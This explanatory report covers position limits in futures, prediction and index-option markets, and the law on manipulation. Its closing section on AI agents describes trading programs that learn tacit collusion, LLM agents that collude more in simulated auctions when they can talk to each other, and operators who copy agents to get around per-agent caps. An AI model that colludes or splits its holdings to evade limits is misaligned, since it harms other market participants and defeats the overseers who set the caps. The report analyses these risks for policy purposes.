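If c is reliably different from zero, positions "Granger-cause" returns, which means that they help predict returns but may not cause them. For example, a fund that reads weather forecasts well may buy wheat the day before a drought report. Its purchases then predict the price rise, although the drought caused it.

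The test can also miss a real effect. Suppose a fund's buying on Monday immediately raises the price by 2 percent, and the price stays there. Tuesday's return is then zero on average, so Monday's buying doesn't help predict it, even though that buying caused the whole rise. The test is more likely to detect the effect if the fund keeps buying for several days, because Monday's purchases then help predict Tuesday's purchases and the price rise they cause.

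When other traders expect a fund to buy, they may move the price before it trades or arrive ready to sell to it, and either response can hide or reverse the usual pattern. Index funds roll their positions at known times each month, so this may help explain why Sanders and Irwin found an effect in the "wrong" direction.

According to the draft that Conaway released, Granger studies tend to find no harm from speculation, and opponents of limits often relied on them. The CFTC's economists warned that the results are unusually sensitive to how the researcher sets up the test. They also cited work by Cheng, Kirilenko and Xiong suggesting that some of these tests may hide the effect of speculation during financial crises, when it could matter most.

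### Studies that did find price effects

Kenneth Singleton, an economist at Stanford, found that growth in index positions over several weeks helped predict oil futures prices around the boom of 2008. The CFTC did not publish weekly index positions in oil, so he estimated them from index positions in farm markets. Sanders and Irwin argue that this method can produce unreliable figures. It works only if money flows into oil and farm commodities in fixed proportions, but some funds buy oil alone.

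Ke Tang and Wei Xiong reported in 2012 that the prices of many American commodities had come to move more closely with oil as index investment grew. The change was greater for commodities in popular indexes than for others, which makes it harder to attribute the change to general economic news, since that should have affected both groups. The finding doesn't show that prices were too high.

Brian Henderson, Neil Pearson and Li Wang came closer to isolating a cause in a 2015 study of notes that banks sold to investors, with payouts linked to commodity prices. When a bank sells such a note, it buys futures to protect itself. These purchases reflect demand for the note, not new information about the commodity, yet the researchers found that futures prices rose when banks bought futures and fell when banks later sold those futures.

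This result shows that financial buying can move prices around particular trades. But such small effects do not add up to a bubble if the price soon falls back or other traders sell in response. A position limit would restrict this buying only if one bank's hedges exceeded the limit and the bank had no exemption.

Researchers also disagree about what makes speculation excessive. Many use an index that the economist Holbrook Working devised in 1960. It starts from the fact that hedgers who sell and hedgers who buy rarely want the same amount, so speculators have to make up the difference. The index measures how much speculation exists beyond that need. If hedgers sell more than they buy:

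T = 1 + (speculators' short positions) ÷ (hedgers' long positions + hedgers' short positions)

Suppose hedgers are short 100,000 contracts and long 60,000, so they need speculators to buy 40,000. If speculators are long 55,000 and short 15,000, then 15,000 of their contracts on each side serve no hedger directly, and T is about 1.09. T was 1.41 for crude oil in 2008, which the CFTC's economists said might look alarming but was similar to past levels in farm markets.

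The index has a serious weakness for judging position limits because it does not measure how speculative contracts are divided among traders. T is 1.09 whether one fund is long all 55,000 speculative contracts or 550 funds are long 100 each. A limit would completely change the first market but not affect the second.

The CFTC's economists concluded that all the studies had drawbacks and none was conclusive, and that anyone who called the debate settled was "simply incorrect". They generally expected more speculators to improve prices, but thought that unusually large positions still posed a risk, perhaps a greater one in oil and during financial crises. Their draft did not represent the agency's official view.

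The draft's publication was disputed. Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, had refused to release it because it summarised other people's studies and was never meant to be public. According to Risk.net's *Massad denies silencing position limits analysis*, he also denied that the agency had censored economists who would have questioned the need for limits. Conaway had criticised the agency's handling of its research, but the draft does not settle the dispute in either side's favour.

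### What an $850 cap did to election prices

In the 2024 American presidential election, people could bet on the same result in markets with very different caps. PredictIt let each trader invest at most $850 in a contract. Traders could take far larger positions on several rivals, including Kalshi, a CFTC-regulated exchange, and Polymarket, an offshore market that uses cryptocurrency. A contract paid $1 if the chosen candidate won, so a price of 53 cents implied roughly a 53 percent chance of winning.

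*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) compared the markets over the last month of the campaign using the Brier score. The score is the squared gap between a forecast and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 53 percent for a candidate who wins scores (1 − 0.53)², or about 0.22.

| Forecaster | Average chance of a Trump win | Score, national race | Score, Georgia | Score, Wisconsin |
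|---|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.125 | 0.261 |
| Kalshi | About 57% | 0.185 | 0.118 | 0.245 |
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.108 | 0.229 |
| Betfair, a British betting exchange | About 58% | 0.176 | 0.120 | 0.265 |
| British bookmakers | About 58% | 0.179 | 0.125 | 0.271 |
| The Economist's polling model | 50–51% | 0.252 | 0.147 | 0.262 |

In the national race, PredictIt was less accurate than every market with looser caps, but more accurate than poll-based forecasts. A trader who believed PredictIt's prices and bet one contract a day against Kalshi's prices would have lost 85 cents of every dollar.

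However, the national scores all depend on one result. Trump won, so the market that gave him the highest chance got the best score. If Kamala Harris had won, PredictIt would have scored about 0.28 and Polymarket about 0.35, and the cap would have looked like an advantage. Using thirty days of prices doesn't help much, because they are all forecasts of the same event.

The difference was smaller in the other contests. PredictIt did slightly worse than Kalshi in Georgia and Wisconsin, but it matched the bookmakers in Georgia and beat them and Betfair in Wisconsin. In the Senate races in Arizona and Ohio, PredictIt and Kalshi nearly tied, scoring 0.119 and 0.117.

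Crane and Strumpf attribute the national gap to which traders set the price. On Kalshi, traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the politics of their home areas did not predict which side they took. A tight cap stops such traders from investing enough to outweigh people who bet on the candidate they like. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Democrats placed 36 percent of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58 percent.

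That contrast is suggestive, but the two measures differ. Crane and Strumpf knew each PredictIt trader's registered party, but only how each Kalshi trader's area had voted. An area's vote is a much weaker guide to one person's politics and would show a smaller gap in any case. Kalshi also supplied the data on its own traders and benefits from the conclusion that its prices are accurate.

Position limits can prevent traders from correcting a wrong price, even when the result is almost certain. Suppose a candidate is sure to win, but a contract that will pay $1 costs 94 cents. A trader limited to $850 can buy 904 contracts and make about $54 before fees, which is little incentive to trade. According to Crane and Strumpf, PredictIt's fees and position limits together kept the prices of such contracts too low in 2020.

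Crane and Strumpf also cite a 2026 study by the economist Eric Zitzewitz of how PredictIt's cap affected prices. Markets can fail to attract large sums for reasons other than a cap. Kalshi's contracts on 24 House districts drew only $236,000 in total, and its score on those races was 0.241, clearly worse than the 0.192 of the poll-based forecaster FiveThirtyEight.

### The trader who bet millions on Trump

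A looser cap also lets one trader push the price. In autumn 2024, one trader used several accounts to build a position on Trump at Polymarket that press reports put at more than $30 million. Under PredictIt's $850 cap, it would have taken more than 35,000 traders to reach that sum.

Polymarket's average price for Trump was 2.4 percentage points above Kalshi's and one to two points above Betfair's and the bookmakers'. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of this gap came from the large trader. The gap could understate his influence, because traders elsewhere watched Polymarket and may have raised prices there too. Polymarket's accuracy can't show whether he distorted the price, because Trump won and a distortion in Trump's favour would have improved its score.

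*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) examines the same danger in a computer simulation. The traders receive imperfect information about an election, update their beliefs and place bets, but one rich trader consistently misjudges a candidate's chances. This trader's bets move the price away from its correct value, and they move it further when the trader has a larger share of the money or makes a larger mistake. The other traders eventually bring the price back, but more slowly if they copy the market or are reluctant to change their minds.

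The recovery partly follows from the assumption that the other traders keep receiving signals centred on the truth. In a real election, nobody receives such a signal until the votes are counted. The simulation still shows that a cap helps most where one trader has a large share of the money and others treat the price as information. Smart and colleagues suggest considering limits on trade sizes or budgets where authorities can enforce them.

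Neither study can show what a limit on wheat or oil does. PredictIt's cap was $850, while the all-months limit for Chicago wheat is worth about $579 million at $6 a bushel. An election contract also has no deliverable supply, so nobody can corner it. The comparison shows that a cap can be tight enough to weaken the traders who correct wrong prices, but a wheat limit of this size poses that risk for very few people.

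### Limits that rarely change anyone's position

A good test would raise the limit in some randomly chosen markets and leave it unchanged in similar ones. In practice, regulators and exchanges tighten limits in a crisis, as the silver exchanges did in January 1980 and SEBI did in 2020, and loosen them when a market has grown or traders complain. Volatility often falls after a crisis whether or not limits change, so a simple before-and-after comparison can overstate the effect of an emergency limit.

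Other limits, such as those on wheat and corn, have been in place for so long that there is no modern period without them for comparison. If squeezes in those markets are now rare, the limits may be the reason, but so may better reporting, larger markets or the threat of prosecution.

Many limits also don't change what most traders do. When the CFTC's economists wrote their draft, the CFTC was proposing a limit of 109,200 crude oil contracts in all months combined. The accountability level, at which a trader had to answer the exchange's questions, was 20,000 contracts, less than a fifth of the proposed limit. If the CFTC had adopted its proposal and oil prices had carried on as before, that would have shown that a limit of 109,200 was too high to matter, but not what a limit of 20,000 would have done.

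## Is it better to cap positions in advance or to punish manipulation afterwards?

Statistics can't show how well position limits work, so the case for them depends partly on how well punishing manipulation afterwards works. Manipulating a commodity price is illegal in the United States even for a trader who stays within every limit. It has been a felony since 1968, and people who lose money to a manipulator can sue. If those penalties reliably deterred corners, there would be much less need for caps.

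### Who knows, who can pay and who gets caught

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the legal economist Shavell compared setting rules in advance with making offenders pay for harm afterwards. He thought the choice depended on who knows more about the risk, whether offenders can pay for the harm, whether they will face a claim, and what each system costs to run.

Penalties afterwards are more attractive when regulators know little beforehand. In a corner, the trader knows whether they plan to demand more wheat than they need. A regulator who sets a limit a year earlier doesn't know what the trader plans or how much wheat will be in the warehouses. But the regulator may know more than the trader about the risk of a forced sale. For example, daily reports can show that five funds hold the same position, which none of the five may realise.

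A fine works only if the offender can pay it. In the earlier worked example, the trader made $20,625 from a squeeze. If one such trader in four is fined, the fine has to exceed $82,500 to make squeezes unprofitable on average. A trader with $50,000 can't pay that, although the threat of prison may still deter them.

A penalty for a risky act can deter people who have too little wealth to be deterred by a penalty for the harm it might cause. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, gives the example of an act that is worth 50 to the person who does it and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the penalty applies only when harm occurs, it deters only people with at least 500 to lose. If a penalty of 100 always follows the act, having 50 to lose is enough. Position limits have this advantage because officials can fine a trader for the size of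 the position before any squeeze.

Corners are hard to hide because they leave traces in prices and shipments, as the 1989 soybean squeeze did. But they may still go unpunished. According to Pirrong's survey, by 2017 British authorities had brought no cases over a corner or squeeze under the EU's market abuse rules, despite strong evidence of a squeeze in cocoa in July 2010.

Position limits impose compliance costs on every large trader, while courts deal only with the few accused of manipulation. But each court case can take years.

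### What a prosecutor has to prove

In a traditional American case of price manipulation, the authorities must prove that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, that the trader caused the artificial price, and that the trader intended to cause it. In the 1980s the CFTC decided several cases in ways that made corners very hard to punish.

In *Cox & Frey* (1987), the CFTC found that two traders could not have made wheat futures artificially expensive because their position was smaller than the deliverable supply, in which it included wheat in Kansas City. Pirrong objects that this wheat was worth more as exports through the Gulf of Mexico, so short sellers would have had to pay extra to bring it to Chicago. Suppose a trader is long 8 million bushels. Chicago has 5 million, and Kansas City has another 10 million that cost 20 cents a bushel more to deliver. The total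 supply is nearly twice the trader's position, but the trader can still raise the price by about 20 cents.

The CFTC also blamed the short sellers for not preparing to deliver. By that reasoning nobody could be guilty of a corner, because a corner succeeds only when some short sellers are still unable to deliver at the end.

In *Indiana Farm Bureau* (1982), the agency held that manipulation required a specific intent to distort the price, and it looked for that intent at the time the trader first took the position. A trader who had not created or exploited a shortage had "a contractual right to stand for delivery" or to charge whatever short sellers would pay. But a trader with a large enough position can squeeze the market just by doing either of these things.

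Pirrong thinks officials can prove intent to manipulate by looking at what the trader does at the end of the contract. In 1989 Ferruzzi took delivery of soybeans that cost about 30 cents a bushel, or $1,500 a contract, more than soybeans on the cash market. A company that only wanted soybeans to process or export would have bought the cheaper ones. This is a good test because it relies on prices rather than confessions or incriminating emails.

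### One case won, one lost

By Pirrong's count, the CFTC had won only one manipulation case in court by 2017. In *DiPlacido v. CFTC* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the agency's finding that a New York floor trader had manipulated the settlement prices of electricity futures.

In *United States v. Radley* (2009), the judge dismissed charges over BP's corner of the propane market in February 2004, partly because using market power is not fraud, deceit or misrepresentation. Cornering is itself an offence, but the Justice Department had chosen to allege fraud and deception instead.

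The CFTC punishes people more often than its court victories suggest. From 2004 to 2009 it collected $445 million in settlements over attempted manipulation and false price reports in energy. But those settlements are weak evidence that penalties deter corners, because lying about a price is a different offence from cornering a market.

In 2010 Congress banned "any manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance", using words taken from securities law, and the CFTC implemented the ban with a rule in 2011. Under that rule, officials can win by proving intentional or reckless deception, without proving that the price was artificial. This makes it easier to punish someone who spreads a false rumour about a crop disease. The rule does much less against corners, because a trader who openly demands delivery may not have deceived anyone. Pirrong would prefer a more exact definition of cornering.

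A position-limit case avoids nearly all of this, because officials need to show only that the trader was over the limit without an exemption.

Even so, regulators can lose simple cases. In October 2026 an Indian tribunal set aside a 14.9 million rupee penalty that the Multi Commodity Exchange had imposed on the broker Ventura, according to Business Standard's *SAT sets aside ₹1.49 crore MCX penalty on Ventura over invalid order*. A Ventura client had allegedly built a 27 percent position in natural gas options, against a limit of 2 percent. But one signatory of the penalty order had left the exchange's committee six months earlier. Ventura also argued that the maximum fine was 200,000 rupees, which the exchange did not dispute.

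### Pirrong's case against caps

Pirrong mainly objects that limits stay the same for years while the risk of a corner changes with supply. Suppose a limit of 1,200 contracts is a quarter of the normal deliverable supply. After a bad harvest, sellers can deliver only 1,000 contracts' worth, and a trader within the limit can squeeze them. After a good harvest, they can deliver 10,000, and the limit stops a trader from holding 2,000 contracts, which would be harmless.

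He also argues that limits restrain the wrong people. A futures market needs hedgers, so limits have to exempt them, but large commercial firms carried out most of the major corners of recent decades.

He sees mainly drawbacks in limits for everyone else. In an article for the Cato Institute, he argued that limits keep out the traders best able to bear risk, make markets less liquid and slow the spread of information. He was responding to a CFTC proposal for energy markets that would have barred exempt hedgers from holding any speculative positions, so some of his criticism applies only to that plan.

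How strong his argument is depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that over ten years 1,000 traders want to exceed a limit, and five of them would use the extra contracts for a squeeze. If the limit costs each of the other 995 traders $50,000, the total cost is about $50 million. If each squeeze would do $10 million of damage, preventing all five saves $50 million, and the limit roughly breaks even. At about the same cost, the limit would save only $10 million if one of the 1,000 traders planned a squeeze, but $200 million if twenty did.

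The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Pirrong documented 124 American corners and squeezes between 1867 and 1921, before federal law restrained them. But according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Olsen*, corners had already become infrequent after 1900, so neither caps nor federal penalties can fully explain their decline.

### What penalties cannot do

Pirrong prefers penalties because the best evidence appears only after a corner ends, when the excess supply reaches the market and the price drops. By then the short sellers have paid the inflated price, and they may wait years for compensation. Minpeco won its verdict against the Hunts eight years after the price of silver collapsed.

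The harm can also far exceed the offender's gain, as it did with Optiver, or the offender's wealth. In the nickel crisis, no fine on a short seller could have covered the margin calls that threatened the LME's members.

Manipulation law doesn't apply to someone who causes losses without meaning to distort the price. Amaranth's winter gas positions, for example, broke no rule. Congress could make funds pay for the damage their forced sales cause, whatever their intent, but a fund that is forced to sell has usually run out of money.

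### SEBI and Jane Street

India's securities regulator, SEBI, has recently used both position caps and enforcement after the fact on index options. In an interim order of July 2025, it accused the American trading firm Jane Street of manipulating the Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares. The order covered 21 option expiry days between January 2023 and May 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *SAT postpones Jane Street hearing to Feb '25* (2026).

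SEBI alleges that Jane Street bought bank shares and futures to hold the index up while it built much larger option positions that would gain when the index fell. Under this alleged scheme, its gains on the options would far exceed its losses on the shares. From January 2023 to March 2025, Jane Street made about 444 billion rupees on index options and lost 77 billion on shares and futures. SEBI calls only 48.4 billion of this unlawful. Jane Street denies manipulation and says its trades were ordinary index arbitrage, which profits from gaps between the price of an index and the prices of the shares in it. Large option profits and smaller losses on shares could result from either manipulation or arbitrage.

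SEBI barred Jane Street from the market before hearing its side, and lifted the ban later that month after the firm deposited the 48.4 billion rupees (about $567 million, according to Republic World's *Securities Appellate Tribunal Directs SEBI to Justify Denial of Documents*, 2025). The deposit deals with one of Shavell's problems, because the firm can't spend or lose the money before the case ends. But SEBI took it without a final finding of guilt. Tiwari's *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing* reports that SEBI's lawyer told the tribunal the regulator would probably withdraw the order if Jane Street could convince SEBI that there had been no manipulation.

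The evidence is also in dispute. Mint's *SAT to pass order in Jane Street ‘manipulation’ case on 21 October* reports that India's National Stock Exchange found no proof of manipulation in a November 2024 review, and that SEBI's own surveillance department found none a month later. Jane Street wants the documents that would explain why SEBI then opened a new investigation, but SEBI says it has to disclose only what it relied on.

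On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on those documents, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*. Fifteen months after the interim order, SEBI was still investigating, and nobody had ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the index.

SEBI set new limits on index options much faster. In May 2025 it capped a trader's net end-of-day position at 15 billion rupees. That cap doesn't cover options that expire earlier in the afternoon, so in September SEBI added a cap of 50 billion rupees during the day. A trader with a 50 billion rupee position who pushes the index by 1 percent gains about 500 million rupees on the options.

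With a numerical limit, traders also know how large a position they may hold. In February 2025 the exchange warned Jane Street about its positions. The firm stopped trading for a few weeks, but says SEBI never told it what counted as "large", according to Tiwari's *Jane Street to SAT*.

The index limits don't cover options on single companies. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian firms over similar trades in smaller, less liquid shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

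### When each tool can replace the other

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked out when it pays to use both tools. Each party chooses how much to spend on precautions, x, so as to minimise:

x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance of having to pay for it, h is the harm and y is the party's wealth. Suppose a fund has $100 million, its collapse would cost others $500 million, and the fund has a 50 percent chance of having to pay. It will take only as much care as if the harm were $50 million, a tenth of the true figure.

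A regulator that doesn't know which parties are the most dangerous has to require the same minimum level of care from all of them. This standard would be unnecessary if every party were certain to pay in full for the harm it caused, but the regulator has to rely on it alone when payment is very unlikely. Between these extremes, the best policy combines liability for harm with a looser standard than regulation alone would require, because the threat of having to pay makes the most dangerous parties take more than the minimum care.

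This supports combining a fairly loose cap with serious penalties, which answers part of Pirrong's complaint about harmless traders. Better detection would allow an even looser cap. The CFTC issued a policy on self-reporting in May 2026, and officials don't have to search for violations that firms report themselves. But while firms can find a breach of a limit in their own records, few will admit that they meant to distort a price.

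Shavell's model is about accidents, so it fits a forced sale better than a corner, whose organiser wants the price to move. Penalties can replace a cap when a wealthy firm pushes a settlement price and the trading records make the case easy to prove. In a delivery month the two tools complement each other, because the cap stops an ordinary speculator from gaining control, while penalties can reach exempt hedgers such as Ferruzzi and traders who secretly act together. Manipulation law cannot replace a cap when a fund is simply too big to sell its positions safely.

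## Would caps on what one AI agent may hold reduce risk or only divide it?

An AI agent is a program, now often built around a language model, that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as buying goods, sending messages or running code, with little human approval. Penalties work badly when the offender can't pay, and an AI agent has no wealth of its own to lose. A victim could sue the owner, but the owner may be poor or hard to find, so a cap set in advance is attractive. A cap on each agent would limit the damage from one faulty or stolen agent, but it wouldn't stop many similar agents from selling at the same moment, and one operator could get around it by creating more agents.

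Much of this argument is an analogy with futures markets. Researchers have simulated bettors with unusually large budgets and trading programs that learn, but the simulations described below did not test a cap on holdings.

### What the cap would count

A futures limit needs a holding that officials can count and a base to compare it with. It also needs a verified identity, a rule for common control, and an authority that sees every venue. The table applies those requirements to four things an agent might hold or use.

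| Resource | Unit | Base for the cap | Identity | Common control | Who sees the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars the agent may spend | The owner's budget | The account holder | Clear within one firm | The owner, but no single bank |
| Market positions | Contracts | Deliverable supply or open interest | The trader named in reports | Existing futures rules | The CFTC for US futures, but not for every foreign or private contract |
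| Computing power | Processor-hours | The provider's capacity | The paying customer | Hard to trace through resellers | Each provider, for its own customers |
| Access quotas | Requests per hour | What the service can handle | The user account | Weak if one person can open several accounts | Each service, for its own users |

Market positions come closest to meeting all five requirements. A firm that trades American futures through agents must already count every account whose trading it controls toward its limit. Ten agents at one grain company, for example, share a single spot-month limit of 1,200 Chicago wheat contracts. A separate cap for each agent would only be an internal safeguard.

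An owner can easily set spending limits because it knows which agents it runs, but the limit must also cover any helpers that an agent creates. If an agent with a $1,000 limit starts ten helpers and each gets its own $1,000, the group can spend $11,000, whereas the total stays at $1,000 if the helpers draw on the first agent's budget.

Like limits on individual speculators, access quotas for individual agents don't cap the total. Suppose an online service can handle 10,000 requests an hour and allows each agent 60. A thousand agents can then send 60,000 without breaking the rule. The service also needs a limit on total requests to prevent an overload.

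Computing power can be counted, but the amount is little guide to the danger, because the same processor-hours could run a medical study or a fraud. The size of a wheat position, by contrast, is fairly directly related to the holder's power to squeeze the wheat market.

### One holder or a hundred

Suppose a single holder's position is divided equally among N agents, each of which trades as the original holder did but at 1/N of the size. The correlation between any two agents' trades is r, where 0 means their trades are unrelated and 1 means they always move together.

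Variance measures how widely the combined trade swings around its average. Each agent's trades have 1/N² of the original variance, so N agents contribute 1/N between them. The tendency of each pair to trade together adds the rest:

variance relative to one holder = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r

| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 91% |
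| 100 | 1% | 30.7% | 90.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 30.1% | 90.0% |

If the original holder's net daily trade was typically 1,000 contracts in either direction, a hundred agents whose trades were uncorrelated would typically trade a net 100 between them. At a correlation of 0.9, they would trade about 949. Dividing the position further would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below 90 percent of the original holder's, however many agents there are. Lowering the correlation to 0.5 would reduce the variance for a hundred agents to 50.5 percent, which no tighter cap could achieve while the correlation stayed at 0.9.

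The same percentages apply to the expected cost of moving the price, if purchases and sales average out to zero and each contract moves the price by the same amount. Suppose each contract sold lowers the price by a tenth of a cent. One agent that sells 10,000 contracts lowers the price by $10 and receives an average of $5 less per contract, which costs it $50,000. If a hundred agents each sell 100 contracts at different times, and the price recovers between sales, each loses $5 and the total is $500. If all hundred sell at the same time, the total is $50,000 again.

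Agents may trade alike because they run on the same model, read the same news or follow similar instructions. The formula uses a single correlation for every pair of agents on every day. In real markets, agents might have a correlation of 0.2 on ordinary days and 0.9 when bad news arrives. A yearly average would then understate the risk on the day of a forced sale. In the earlier example, the ten funds with identical finances drove the price as low as one large fund would have, which corresponds to a correlation of 1.

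### What a cap still prevents when agents act alike

Some harms can still affect only one agent even when all the agents' trades are highly correlated. Suppose an owner has $1 million and gives each of a hundred agents $10,000. A thief who steals one agent's password gets at most $10,000, even if the agents buy and sell together. If the thief instead finds a flaw in software that all the agents use, the whole $1 million is at risk.

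A cap on what each agent holds can divide the risk of an ordinary mistake without reducing the expected loss. Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of losing everything it holds. The expected loss is $10,000 whether one agent holds $1 million or a hundred agents share it equally. If the hundred agents fail independently, the chance of losing the full million is practically zero, but the chance that at least one fails rises to about 63 percent. The owner has exchanged a small chance of ruin for frequent small losses. If all hundred have the same fault and always fail together, the owner still has a 1 percent chance of losing the full million.

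An owner who would go bankrupt after losing $1 million is better off with frequent small losses than with a rare loss of that size. Other people are better off too if the harm to them grows faster than the loss, as it does when a bankruptcy leaves a broker unpaid.

A cap can also reduce market power when the agents belong to different owners. Similar forecasts might lead them all to buy wheat, but each would have an incentive to leave the costly deliveries to the others, as with the twelve traders in the earlier squeeze. The cap no longer has this effect if one owner collects all the profits.

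*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. A cap seems most useful in a conflict, because an agent with fewer resources can do less damage to a rival. It does little for agents that need to coordinate their sales but cannot, and it can make collusion worse.

### Programs that learn to hold back

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which trading programs have advance information on what an asset is worth. The programs profit by buying when the price is below that value and selling when it is above, but their own orders push the price towards the value and shrink the profit. The other participants are traders who buy and sell at random, investors who respond only to the price, and a market maker who sets it.

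The main experiment has two programs that can't communicate. Each uses Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for every order size in every situation and adjusts the score after each result. A situation consists of the asset's current value, its previous value and the previous price. At first a program mostly tries order sizes at random, and later it mostly picks the one with the best score. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and continued each until no program had changed its strategy for a million rounds in a row.

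In a market with little random trading, the programs averaged about 0.75 on a scale where 0 is the profit from ordinary competition and 1 is the profit of a perfect cartel. Their profits were about 10 percent above the competitive level.

They did this by placing smaller orders, which moved the price less. When the price moved as if someone had traded heavily, both programs switched to large orders for about two rounds. This hurt them both, which discouraged either from trading heavily in the first place. When the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' memory, the score fell to zero. This is good evidence that, in the simulation, the programs were using the price to monitor each other's trading.

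Collusion also appeared in markets with a lot of random trading, but for a different reason. When bad luck turned a large order into a heavy loss, the program avoided that order size afterwards, so it never corrected the low score it had given that size. After good luck, it kept using the same size and gradually corrected the high score. The programs therefore became too cautious, which happened to raise their joint profits. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity" and warn that a rule restricting the programs' memory might prevent the first kind of collusion but strengthen the second.

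A cap on holdings would not stop either kind of collusion, because the colluding programs trade less than competitors would. In the model, two competitors each order a third of the amount that would move the price all the way to the asset's true value, while two cartel members each order a quarter. A cap at one-third would not affect the cartel, and a cap at one-quarter would force competitors to order as little as the cartel does. Position limits are designed to stop traders from accumulating too much, as in a corner, so they are the wrong remedy for traders who profit by trading less.

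A cap might still help if it brought more independent traders into the market. When Dou and colleagues raised the number of trading programs from two to nine, the collusion score fell steadily in the market with a lot of random trading. In the market with less random trading, it fell once there were at least four programs. But they changed the number of traders without limiting anyone's position. Nine programs with one owner would not need to learn to collude, because the owner could instruct them to.

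The traders were also unusually alike. Dou and colleagues write in an earlier version of the paper that all the programs used the same algorithm with identical settings. They think this similarity helps collusion but isn't essential to it, and suggest that trading firms could end up coordinating through a shared foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other systems are built on).

The study is a proof of concept that had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. Its programs are far simpler than language models and needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to reach stable behaviour, so real programs might never have enough time to learn the same behaviour. Newer methods may be much faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) simulated two firms whose programs set prices for competing products. The programs could reach a collusive outcome within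 50,000 rounds, and in 36 percent of the simulations they had learned punishments that made it unprofitable to stop colluding for a single round. But these programs were selling products, and in most simulations the punishments were not strong enough to make collusion each program's best choice.

There is less evidence about how agents behave when they can communicate. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on trading, describes a 2025 experiment with AI agents in simulated auctions. Sellers tended to collude more when they could communicate directly. The tendency differed between models, and instructions about oversight or urgency changed the agents' behaviour. A supervisor might therefore learn more from the agents' messages than from the size of their holdings, although the programs in the earlier simulation needed no messages.

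The financial writer Aaron Brown argues in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (Brown, 2025) that "collusion" is the wrong word, because people can't collude without an agreement, and Dou and colleagues say themselves that there was none. Changing the word wouldn't make the simulated prices any more accurate, but it matters for a cap, because the futures rule on acting together requires at least an unspoken agreement. Programs that had separately learned to hold back would probably still count as separate traders.

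### Forty bettors with the same mistake

Smart and colleagues built a simulated election market that gives a rough idea of what happens when a large position is divided. They put one rich bettor among a hundred well-informed ones and ran the market 100 times for each budget they gave the rich bettor. This bettor always valued the contract at 60 cents, about ten cents too high. To cause a meaningful price error, the bettor needed about 40 percent of all the money in the market, roughly 67 times as much as the average bettor had.

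In a simplified version of the model, the price error equals the rich bettor's share of the money multiplied by the error in their valuation. If the bettor has 40 percent of the money and a valuation ten cents too high, the price is four cents too high.

Now suppose a cap replaces this bettor with forty AI agents that each have 1 percent of the money. By the same formula, if every agent overvalues the contract by ten cents, each adds a tenth of a cent and the price is still four cents too high. If the agents instead make unrelated mistakes of about ten cents in either direction, the mistakes mostly cancel out and the price is typically off by about 0.6 cents. The cap makes the price more accurate only if the agents don't all make the same mistake.

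Smart and colleagues did not test this split, but when they gave all the bettors a bias in the same direction, the price became less accurate as the bias grew. In their main experiments, each bettor received separate information with its own random errors. Agents that run on the same model and read the same articles would not meet that condition.

With a rich bettor who had 30 percent of the money, a small or moderate tendency among the others to follow the market made little difference to how quickly the price recovered. When the others relied on the price alone, it recovered noticeably more slowly and swung back and forth.

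### One operator, many agents

Computer scientists call it a "Sybil attack" when one person creates many false identities to gain more influence than the rules allow. In financial markets, Salomon similarly used its customers' names to exceed the Treasury's cap, and other firms recruited employees to submit small bids. Those schemes needed real customers or willing employees, whereas an operator can copy an AI agent in moments.

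Suppose a market lets each agent hold $10,000, and an operator with one agent wants to hold $1 million because it expects to earn an extra $50,000. The operator needs 99 more agents. If registration costs $5 each, it pays $495 and the cap hardly affects it. The fee would have to exceed about $505 per agent to make the plan unprofitable. At that price, an honest user whose only agent manages $1,000 would spend about half of that money on registration.

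A better rule would cap the combined holdings of all the agents that belong to one person or company. Each agent would need an identifier linked to a verified owner, since one that only distinguishes between programs would not show which holdings to combine. Any helper the agent creates would need the same link. The market would then add up the holdings, as futures regulators do with accounts under common control.

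Nechepurenko points out that customer identity checks can't reveal every real owner behind an account, or a hedge that the owner holds elsewhere. Stricter deposit requirements can also encourage traders to split a position across accounts. Smart and colleagues contrast Kalshi, which verifies its users and sets limits for each contract, with Polymarket, where users trade under pseudonyms. Kalshi can therefore limit how much each person holds, while a limit on Polymarket would in practice apply to each account.

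Grouping positions by owner also misses the similarity that matters most for simultaneous selling. If a thousand unrelated customers use agents built on one company's model, a single faulty update could make all the agents sell. Counting these customers as one trader would go too far, because under a limit of 19,300 wheat contracts each customer's share would be about 19, however independent their reasons for trading. Requiring large traders to report which model makes their decisions would be more sensible. A supervisor could then see that, say, 60 percent of a market depended on the same model, and test how those agents would respond to a fall in price.

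### Separate markets for agents

Another approach is to design the market so that its operator can see everyone's holdings from the start. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a "sandbox economy" in which agents trade mainly with one another, perhaps in their own currency. In one example, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way, receives some of the currency as compensation, and later spends it on something its user cares about more.

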